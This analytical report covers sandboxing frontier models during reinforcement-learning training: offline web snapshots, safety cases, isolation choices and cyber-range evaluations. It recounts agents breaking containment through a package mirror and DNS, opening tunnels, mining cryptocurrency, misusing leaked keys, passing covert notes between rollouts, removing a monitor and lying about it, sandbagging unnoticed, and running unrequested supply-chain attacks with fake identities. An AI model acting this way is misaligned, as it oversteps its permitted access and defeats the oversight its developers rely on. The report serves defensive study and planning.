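OpenAI may not have been the first to do this. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks earlier. This account is second-hand, and "limiting" could mean anything from a complete ban during training to a shorter list of permitted sites, so it is weak evidence that leading developers are converging on offline training. OpenAI plans to keep its own ban until better safeguards "justify broader internet access".

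### Whether saved pages prepare a model for the live web

A model trained only on saved pages may do badly on live ones. Real websites change between visits, require logins and return errors, and submitting a form on them has consequences. A model trained on copies could learn to assume that a page it read a minute ago is still accurate. Poor performance on live sites would be a commercial problem for OpenAI, whose products include agents that browse the web and operate applications. According to Lowyat.NET's article, it is unclear how effective the approach will be in practice.

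OpenAI replied, according to ETV Bharat, that models don't need the internet for training or for most testing because they can learn the same skills offline. There is some precedent for this in WebArena, an independent research project that 虎嗅网 points to. It provides a shopping site, a forum and other working websites that testers can host themselves, and it checks the outcome of each task, such as whether a requested code repository now exists.

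WebArena shows that simulated websites can be much richer than saved text. But it is a test, so it reveals little about how well training on simulations carries over to the real web. The best evidence would come from training two copies of a model, one on live pages and one on saved ones, and scoring both on live tasks. Without that evidence, OpenAI's reply is plausible but rests on the company's own judgement. The word "most" also implies that some evaluations need a live connection.

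Saved pages have training advantages unrelated to security. Every rollout in a group can use the same pages, so differences in reward are less likely to come from a website changing between rollouts. The developer can also delete pages that contain the answers, which could matter a lot because OpenAI found that the vast majority of cheating in its training involved looking up answers on public websites or in version histories.

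Offline training could also make attacks more likely, because a collection of saved pages is always incomplete and some tasks will depend on a missing page. OpenAI observed that its models probed their environment especially often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. In May, an agent that could not open the online documents its task referred to tried to attack the package mirror. The September escape began similarly. According to 虎嗅网, the model had to identify a person from clues and started looking for other connections after its search tools found nothing.

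A developer can reduce this risk by checking that the saved pages are enough to solve each task. But OpenAI admits that, at the scale of its training runs, it is difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. An offline environment therefore puts the targets of many attacks out of reach, but it may lead to more attempts if it lacks pages the model needs.

### A written case before a run continues

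OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would have developers justify in writing whichever arrangement they choose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, a practice that comes from safety-critical industries, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the practice before deployment, and believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

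"Continuing" matters because a case written only at the start would describe the weakest model of the run. If the developer has to renew the case, the evidence can keep up with the model as it trains.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the guidelines' recommendations on containment. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, research infrastructure and outer perimeter using checkpoints from the frontier run, after analyzing the safety of doing so. They should also attack every service the model could touch during training, including the store of saved web pages. The guidelines recommend keeping transcripts in write-once storage, so that nobody can alter them later, and using a monitoring system that alerts a person and can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models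 inside or outside the company.

A containment case might start from the claim that no policy in this run can reach the checkpoints from a sandbox. The developer would then argue that code cannot leave the virtual machine, that the network would block it if it did, and that staff would stop the run in time if the network failed too. Writing out this argument would show whether several steps depend on the same piece of software. It would also show how the evidence for the two approaches to isolation differs, since an auditor can check that no cable leads out of a separate machine, while the claim that a hypervisor will hold rests on tests in which nobody broke it.

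Test results also need careful reading. In its October statement, OpenAI claimed only that its attacking agents had failed to find an internet route that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. There could still be routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that would set off an alarm. Both kinds might be acceptable, but a good safety case would have to explain why.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Even so, it has made large-scale attacks on its own environment part of the safety cases used to decide whether frontier training can proceed. According to the November post, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company that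 wants to continue the run still writes the case, gathers the evidence and judges the result. This is better than no written case, but it gives outsiders limited reason for confidence.

### Walls against a model that finds new flaws

The moderate and stronger answers differ on whether software walls on shared hardware can hold against a model that finds previously unknown flaws. Supporters of hardened sharing rely on an attacker needing several flaws at once. If each of two independent layers has a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a run, both fail in only 1 run in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a single flaw that defeats both layers, the total risk is about 11 in 10,000. Nearly all of that comes from the shared flaw, so a third layer with the same weakness would hardly help.

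Virtual machines on the same server depend on the same processor and hypervisor, so they share any flaws in them. In OpenAI's October exercises, agents escaped from virtual machines, and agents in two virtual machines on the same server exchanged messages through the timing of the processor's cache. The researchers had given hints in most of the cache tests, and a channel for messages is far less dangerous than control of a server. But agents on different physical machines don't share a processor cache, so separation would have closed this channel before anyone discovered it.

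Moving the model to separate machines would not have protected against the flaws in the metrics, logging and authentication services, because those machines could have contacted the services just as easily. Once the developer has removed or isolated those services, only a gateway is left to defend. The gateway is also software, but it is small enough for engineers to examine closely.

OpenAI tries to find unknown flaws before they can be exploited. It gives its attacking agents source code and configuration files that a policy in training would normally lack, and it expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. It also accepts that sandboxes alone are not enough, so it adds monitoring. But monitors have weaknesses too. The Vanguard USA reports that an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about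 it.

Hardened sharing relies on the developer finding flaws before the policy does. This seems likely when the policy is much weaker than the developer's best model, because the developer can use the stronger model to search for flaws. In a frontier run, the developer loses that advantage because the best attacker available is an earlier checkpoint of the same policy, and the final version may find flaws that the checkpoint missed.

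## Whether current models are able to break out: the cyber-capability evaluations

How long hardened sharing stays secure depends on how well models can attack computers. To reach a training run's checkpoints, code in a sandbox first has to find a service it can contact, such as a package mirror. It then has to exploit a flaw in that service or in the sandbox itself, either an old unpatched flaw or one the model discovers. It usually also has to gain administrator privileges and move from machine to machine until it reaches storage or the control plane. If staff are watching, it has to finish before they respond to an alarm.

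Capture-the-flag tasks and exploit benchmarks measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws, usually one at a time. Cyber ranges, simulated networks of many machines, measure whether a model can explore a network, raise its privileges and move through it in one continuous attack. In both, testers tell the model to attack, so other tests are needed to learn whether it would attack unasked.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

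*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. In a later comparison, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, so two companies had reached about the same level.

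These tasks test skills in isolation. To test them together, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The network has about 20 machines in four segments, and the model starts with access to it, much as a policy in training starts with code running inside a cluster. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens.

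In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for May. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

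With only ten attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is more capable. If the two were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by at least that much nearly one time in five by chance. The Cooling Tower result makes chance a less likely explanation, and AISI concludes that its estimate of the frontier can change noticeably with later versions of the same model. For developers, this may be the most important result of the two rounds, because it supports repeating capability tests throughout a training run.

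### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also measures a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's single-skill tasks. AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date:

horizon after *t* months = horizon now × 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time)

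In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. If a developer reviews its isolation once a year, the horizon would grow between reviews by a factor of about 2.8 under the older estimate and about 5.9 under the newer one.

The estimate is reasonably stable. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and the software engineering horizons measured by METR, a research non-profit, imply 4.2 months. But two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both of AISI's trends. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, including the longest, which takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite can no longer measure where such a model begins to fail. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

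A time horizon also doesn't measure the probability that a model will escape. To use one to set a date for stronger isolation, a developer would need to know how many hours an expert would take to get from one of its sandboxes to its checkpoints. Few if any developers have published this figure, but they could get a rough estimate by hiring a team of human attackers.

### A hardened network with no planted route

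"The Last Ones" contains deliberate weaknesses and lacks active defenders. AISI's next major result, in December 2026, came from a range without the deliberate weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network has separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated endpoint protection. The model had no login credentials and was told only to gain administrative control of the research area.

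GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

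AISI mistakenly misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems from the start without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network. This matters a good deal to a company worried about outside attackers, but less to a developer whose policy already runs code inside its network. However, a sandbox with strict network rules would give the policy a worse starting position than the models had in this test.

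Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

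Zero Energy is a small network of Windows machines, while the large training clusters described in published accounts rely heavily on Linux containers and Kubernetes. The result shows that these models can plan and carry out a long attack through unfamiliar defences, but not that they can break out of a microVM.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had released its first model treated as High, the level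 below, in February. The Critical designation requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

OpenAI's experts gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a hardened operating-system kernel and told it to find a way in, without offering ideas of their own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra found several unknown flaws and within 12 hours had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. An exploit of this kind in a kernel that containers share could let code escape its container and take over the host. However, OpenAI has not named the operating system, and Astra had resources that few models in training have, including web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that share the work).

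OpenAI also built Sandbox Bench, probably the published test closest to an attack on training infrastructure. Its 22 targets are modelled on software in OpenAI's internal systems and comprise five runtimes, which execute programs; fourteen parsers, which read files; and three egress proxies, which control which outside systems a sandbox can contact. Almost all the flaws involved were previously unknown. Astra broke four of the runtimes, five of the parsers and one of the proxies.

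OpenAI adds that its security does not depend on any of these programs resisting attack, since containers and hardened virtual machines surround the runtimes. This is a fair defence of the runtimes, but the proxy is more worrying, because an intruder who controls the outbound connection may not need to defeat the virtual machine. The parser results also weaken the argument that runs without tools are harmless, although file parsers are usually more complicated than a program that extracts a number from a mathematics solution.

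Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides an outside check. The company tested Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, on shorter tasks and on long attack scenarios.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real products | Irregular, FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Breaking software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI, Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
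| Attacking a simulated network, short tasks | Irregular, Atomic Challenges | 94% | 100% |
| Carrying a long attack through to the end | Irregular, CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Taking over a hardened network | AISI, Zero Energy | no attempts | all completed runs |
| Evasion | Irregular, Atomic Challenges | 51% | 52% |

Astra is far better than its predecessor at finding security flaws and sustaining an attack, but no better at evading detection. If the same is true of other models, monitoring will become less effective more slowly than software barriers will. That strengthens the case for letting a model share infrastructure with the system that trains it, as long as someone acts on the alarms.

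Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. But OpenAI reports successful attacks on a hardened kernel and the official release of a browser. Effort may explain much of the difference. Astra took 41 hours in total to exploit the browser, with web access and subagents, while Irregular tested without the public internet. OpenAI also chose its own targets and judged the results itself. Both OpenAI and Irregular report that Astra finds new flaws in widely used software, but the claim that it can defeat well-hardened systems depends more on OpenAI's own reporting and on a small number of targets.

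### Attacks that the testers did not request

A model that can break out may never try to. AISI tested whether models would try, using simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder corrupts software that other people will install. It gave models a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so no real systems were at risk. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

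Before its public release, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

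Clearer instructions made attacks much less frequent. In a comparison that the system card reports separately, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the task description did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when it more explicitly ruled this out. Developers should write the clearer instruction, but a 0.4% rate would still mean about 400 attacks in 100,000 rollouts of this kind.

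OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, and planted decoy flags in the surrounding infrastructure, including an internal Python package registry. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did.

Both results can be correct because OpenAI's decoys were inside the test infrastructure, while AISI's targets were on a simulated internet. OpenAI says that it penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in training but did not train Astra on this test. Astra may have learned to leave nearby infrastructure alone without learning to stay within scope in general, so a developer cannot take a clean score in one setting as evidence of restraint in another.

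Both tests are weaker evidence than their percentages suggest, because Astra often considers whether its environment is simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, AISI's figure overstates the danger. AISI does not yet know how much this matters, and in earlier real incidents, models attacked after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated.

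### Half a year behind the frontier

Most developers are not training a model like Astra. Many further train an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

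GLM-5.2 trailed Claude models by different amounts on two sorts of test. On single-skill tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that range than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence, since it has few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track during a long task.

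If the lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match the Mythos Preview of April 2026 between August and November 2026. They would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. AISI warns against assuming this, because its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps of spring 2026. The dates are still useful for planning, since a smaller developer that builds a cluster now will probably keep it for more than seven months.

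How these results apply to smaller developers depends on which models they train. AISI picked the strongest open models it could find, so its estimate does not apply to a small research model. A developer that continues training GLM-5.2 starts with a model whose single-task skills were at the frontier in February. The developer also lacks some of the protections around a closed model. Refusals are easy to train away, and although V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI got past this by repeating the request.

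AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At these prices, a developer with a modest budget could test the model it is training against a copy of its sandbox many times during a training run.

### Conditions that overstate or understate the danger

Several test conditions make models look more dangerous than a policy in training would be. In the ranges and exploit tests, the model is explicitly told to attack, while a policy that is fixing software bugs has a different task and usually an easier way to earn reward. The early ranges have no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no people or AI responded to incidents. Some of its Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and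 its software patches predated September 2026. OpenAI gave Astra source code for its kernel and Sandbox Bench targets, but this helps less than it sounds, because Linux, Kubernetes and much of the other software in training clusters are open source.

Memorization can inflate scores too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of known flaws in a browser component, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by exploiting another it remembered, so OpenAI suspects contamination. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer set of flaws, disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Remembered exploits are also useful against a real cluster whose owner is slow to patch it.

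Tests run with safeguards switched off overstate the danger from a public product. They overstate the danger from a model in training less, because a developer may run training without the filters it applies to customers' requests. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, including in training runs, so the tests somewhat overstate the danger to OpenAI's current cluster. They could be realistic for a developer without such monitoring.

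Token budgets could make the evaluations either overstate or understate what a model could do in training. The median Zero Energy solution used 73.1 million tokens. If a coding rollout used 500,000, the attack would take as many tokens as 146 rollouts, so a single short rollout could not repeat it. But rollouts that leave each other messages can divide the work, as the agents on OpenAI's package mirror did, and long agentic tasks may have much larger budgets. AISI's test setup also limits models' performance. It caps time-horizon tasks at 2.5 million tokens and uses simple supporting software, and AISI expects models would do better on its ranges with more than 100 million tokens.

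Models might also hide what they can do. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. The results give no sign that Astra does this uninstructed, but a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model can underperform undetected.

No independent evaluator has published a test against a live training cluster, and it is hard to know whether existing evaluations overstate or understate models' ability to break out of one. Real clusters have security staff and stronger virtual machines than most cyber ranges, but they also have forgotten credentials and thousands of changing environments. OpenAI's October exercises against its own training environment come closest to such a test. Smaller organizations could do something similar. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's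 engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in their own research platform.

The timing of tests is probably the biggest reason they understate the danger. Developers and outside evaluators usually publish results for a finished or nearly finished model, but the developer has to choose the isolation before training begins, when only the previous model's scores are available. GPT-5.6 Sol broke one of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench and never solved Zero Energy. A developer that had planned Astra's training environment around those scores would have prepared for a much weaker attacker than Astra turned out to be.

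## What models have attempted during training

Evaluations mostly show what a finished model does, often after testers have told it to attack. Fewer records show models trying to get past a boundary during training. A break-in during an evaluation causes a security incident and a misleading score, but it doesn't change the model's weights. If a break-in during training earns reward, the next gradient update makes similar behaviour more likely in later rollouts.

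Public accounts often blur training and evaluation. OpenAI's timeline of the events before the Hugging Face break-in describes an agent's request of 12 May as being about a file missing from its "evaluation", but the report's main text places that agent in a training run. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, found the same ambiguity in OpenAI's public presentation. He concluded from a mention of a reward signal that OpenAI had been training a model, and he suspects that this is key to understanding what went wrong. He may well be right, but that depends on which behaviour the signal rewarded.

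### From copied answers to attacks

Most cheating in training doesn't involve crossing a security boundary. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setting for training coding agents. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on about 6,000 programming tasks, which raised its score on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%. In a run like this, a model can often pass the tests most easily by copying the reference solution, which may be in the repository's history or on a public website.

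A policy that finds the answer to its task in the sandbox or on a website has usually read something it had access to, using commands it was allowed to run. It has gained no new privileges and reached no machine beyond those its task permits. The developer can fix this by removing the answer or blocking the website. A stronger sandbox would not help if the answer were inside it.

Copied answers still matter for security because of how training assigns credit. He and colleagues note that the reward usually depends on the outcome, and that the trainer applies it to every training sample made from the rollout. In their coding runs, a rollout produced 2.4 samples on average, because events such as a summary of earlier work can split it. So if a policy searches forty directories and finds a leaked solution in the last one, the update reinforces the searching as well as the copying. A policy trained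 this way may search further the next time it finds no solution nearby, and eventually reach a security boundary.

Some training frameworks could make this worse. He and colleagues warn that some weight the update by sample, so rollouts that split into more samples count for more. Long searches probably split more often than quick fixes. If so, these frameworks would reinforce a successful long search more than a short honest solution.

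The same design also limits what the trainer can see. When the agent runs inside its own supporting software, the trainer receives only the text sent to the model and the text it returned. Any record of what a command did on the network has to come from another source, such as the sandbox's logs or a firewall.

### The ROME alerts

*Let It Flow* describes a case in which a firewall gave the first warning. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was building a coding agent, ROME, from the open Qwen3 family of models. ROME was much less capable than the frontier models that AISI tested in 2026. The team describes models with more than 100 billion parameters as "larger" than ROME, which scored 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified, only one point above the nine-billion-parameter model of He and colleagues.

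Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from servers where a team was training an AI agent. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared their timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs, the team saw the agent issue the commands that led to it.

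In the most serious instance, the agent opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Blocking incoming connections does little to stop such a tunnel, because the connection starts from inside, and whoever is at the other end can use it to get in. The team also found that GPU capacity had been used to mine cryptocurrency instead of for training. The prompts contained no instructions to open a tunnel or mine cryptocurrency, and the tasks required neither.

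It is unclear where the affected sandboxes ran. The team's sandbox manager, ROCK, has its own control plane and its own worker program on each machine, and a small proxy is supposed to enforce rules on each sandbox's outgoing traffic. This design does not require sandboxes to run on GPU machines. However, the alerts came from "training servers" and the mining used GPUs, which suggests that at least some sandboxes ran on GPU machines or could start work on them. The team may also have used "training servers" loosely to mean every machine in the project. The team does not explain how the tunnel got past the proxy, which may have been missing, too permissive or defeated.

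### What the ROME account leaves unproved

The team does not report that the model escaped in order to make money, and it doesn't mention any earnings, stolen weights or attempt to avoid being shut down. It calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but even that explanation goes further than the published evidence.

The team does not say which model was responsible, writing only of "the agent" and never naming a version of ROME. The account appears in a passage about assembling training data, which the team produced with several models, including larger ones that served as teachers. But it also mentions traces from reinforcement learning, which suggests that the agent was a policy in training.

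The timestamps are also weaker evidence than they appear. ROCK can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so some agent is executing code at almost any moment. A match in time therefore means little unless the team also matched the machine or the network address. The logs of the agent's commands are better evidence, but the team did not publish them or say how many episodes were involved.

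Even if the agent did issue the commands, it may not have chosen to mine cryptocurrency. The team drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories for its tasks, and public software sometimes contains hidden mining programs. If the agent installed an infected package, it would have started the mining unknowingly. The team considered an outside intruder early on but doesn't discuss infected packages in its account.

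To show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour, the team would have needed to measure how often it occurred at different points in training. There is no sign that the tunnel or the mining earned reward. The evidence shows at most that an agent under development ran code that crossed network boundaries, probably on its own initiative, and that a cloud provider's firewall detected this before the people running the training did. This is still useful because making an outbound connection takes little skill when the network allows it.

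In response, the team concentrated on the model. It sorted the problems in its logs into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It then built tasks with hidden temptations, such as a code-editing job where changing a protected system file would be a convenient shortcut, and paired them with examples of safe behaviour for later training. The account mentions no change to the network or the sandboxes. Training of this kind may make attempts rarer, but it does not close any route that is already open to the model.

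### OpenAI's training runs in May 2026

OpenAI's record shows more clearly than the ROME account why agents began to probe. Before the incident, most of its agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other, though OpenAI let some delegate work to other agents and exchange messages. OpenAI's technical report describes a series of tasks in May that required something the agent could not get.

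| Date | What the agent lacked | What it tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | online documents linked from a spreadsheet task | to reach the internet through the package mirror | failed, but left a file on the mirror |
| 12 May | a protein database file | to ask other agents for the file in a note on the mirror | created the first post on the message board |
| 13 May | the same file, for another agent in the same experiment | to search the web through a permitted service, then to use a stranger's exposed Hugging Face access key | used an outsider's credential without permission |
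| By 26 May | internet access | to reach the internet through a flaw in the mirror, partly with information from other agents' notes | succeeded |

OpenAI accidentally made the spreadsheet task impossible. It had blocked internet access, a sensible precaution, but had not checked that the task could still be done. The agent reasoned for a long time, then attacked the mirror, one of the few things it could reach.

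Agents could leave the notes without breaking in, because the shared credential for installing packages also let them write files that others could read. From 13 May, other agents probing the mirror found such notes and began to add their own. This breached the boundary between rollouts, which OpenAI had assumed but not enforced.

The activity may have started earlier, because in OpenAI's timeline agents first wrote a file to the mirror on 20 April, 18 days before the spreadsheet task. In a separate episode on 26 May, agents used the permitted web service to find six exposed Hugging Face access keys and set up a relay on that company's site. They first used the relay 50 minutes after their first write to an outside platform. OpenAI describes this episode as part of an unrelated research workload and does not say whether it was training, so it cannot safely be counted as a training case.

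Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's internal team saw the message board about a month before the June security alert. A delay like this does more harm in training than in an evaluation, because every further update can build on the behaviour.

Almost all of the evidence about May comes from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at the company's offices examining the July events, but their remit did not cover the earlier training incidents. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for including almost none of the models' actual reasoning, so outsiders cannot check how the company classified it. The basic facts are probably true, because they embarrass OpenAI, but it is less certain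 that they are complete. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not disclosed another episode, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki.

### Probing that earned reward

OpenAI later searched its models' written reasoning and found that out-of-bounds probing had risen during one of the training runs behind its research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply.

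Some of the probing earned reward. Besides the agent that copied a hidden software library, OpenAI describes one that had to publish a post on a social media site running inside its environment. The post's "updated" time had to show a particular date, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent explored widely, found that its browser had more privileges than it should have, and used them to take full control of the environment and change the time. It received the reward because the post then showed the right date.

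The model seems to have damaged nothing outside the environment, and a human tester might admire its solution. But the training update reinforced both the clever workaround and the seizure of administrator rights, because it could not separate the two.

Impossible tasks make this reinforcement unusually strong. In the earlier GRPO example, one success by tampering among seven honest failures got an advantage of about +2.65, and a single attack that solves an impossible task would get the same. If the task were solvable, and four of the eight rollouts succeeded honestly, one succeeded by attack and three failed, the mean reward would be 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48. The attack and each honest success would then get an advantage of roughly +0.77. The impossible task therefore reinforces the attack more than three times as strongly, and it reinforces no honest rollouts.

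This requires a grader that can reward the result. If a task is impossible because an online file is out of reach, an agent that gets the file can complete the task and earn the reward. But if the stored answer is wrong, only an attack on the grader would earn the reward.

The rise that OpenAI observed may have causes other than reward. Rollouts may be longer later in a run, which gives the policy more opportunity to go out of bounds. The mix of tasks may also change, or more of the infrastructure may be broken. OpenAI picked the run for study because of what its model later did, so the run may not be typical. The rewarded cases prove that the incentive existed, but they do not show how much of the rise it explains. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, one with rewards for out-of-bounds success and one without them, and comparing how often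 each probes.

Legitimate training partly explains the growth of communication between agents. The agents had a tool for collaborating and earned reward when they collaborated well, and OpenAI believes some generalized from this to collaborating where the developer had forbidden it. Some first left notes in shared systems as a memory aid for themselves, or to test the system. Others found the notes, inferred that other agents were present, and began to reply.

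### A penalized attempt in September

On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got past its network restrictions even though the reward signal penalized doing so. Press reports disagree about the date, partly because they don't distinguish between the escape, OpenAI's report on it and the pause that followed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* both use OpenAI's date, 20 September.

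The agent's search tool failed to identify the writer of a blog post, so the agent tried to query other search engines directly, according to Business Standard. Those requests failed too. It then guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of the ability to find obscure information, downloaded the test's questions and scoring program from the stored web, and looked for the answer there. Up to this point, it was trying to cheat with material OpenAI had left accessible to it.

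When that failed too, the agent began to test the network. The web proxy blocked its attempt to contact a public chatbot. But the environment's name-lookup service, which translates website names into network addresses, could still reach the public internet, and the agent used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. After getting a correct answer to a test question, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task. In the other four, the agent sought broader internet access by asking for ways to search the web, fetch pages or open a tunnel.

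One rollout moved from a poor search tool to a copied test and then to a forbidden connection, which shows how easily ordinary reward hacking can lead to an attack. The boundary between the training environment and the internet failed, but there is no indication that the rollout reached the model's weights, the control plane or another company's private systems.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes but that the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours after the flag, according to Forkast, or after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard. Staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped. OpenAI then added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access, and restricted which names the environment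 can look up. It also paused its most capable models more widely. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

According to Business Standard, OpenAI permanently abandoned this model's training, although the reward signal had penalized the attempt as intended. A penalty comes only after the rollout, so it could not have prevented this attempt, but it can make another one less likely.

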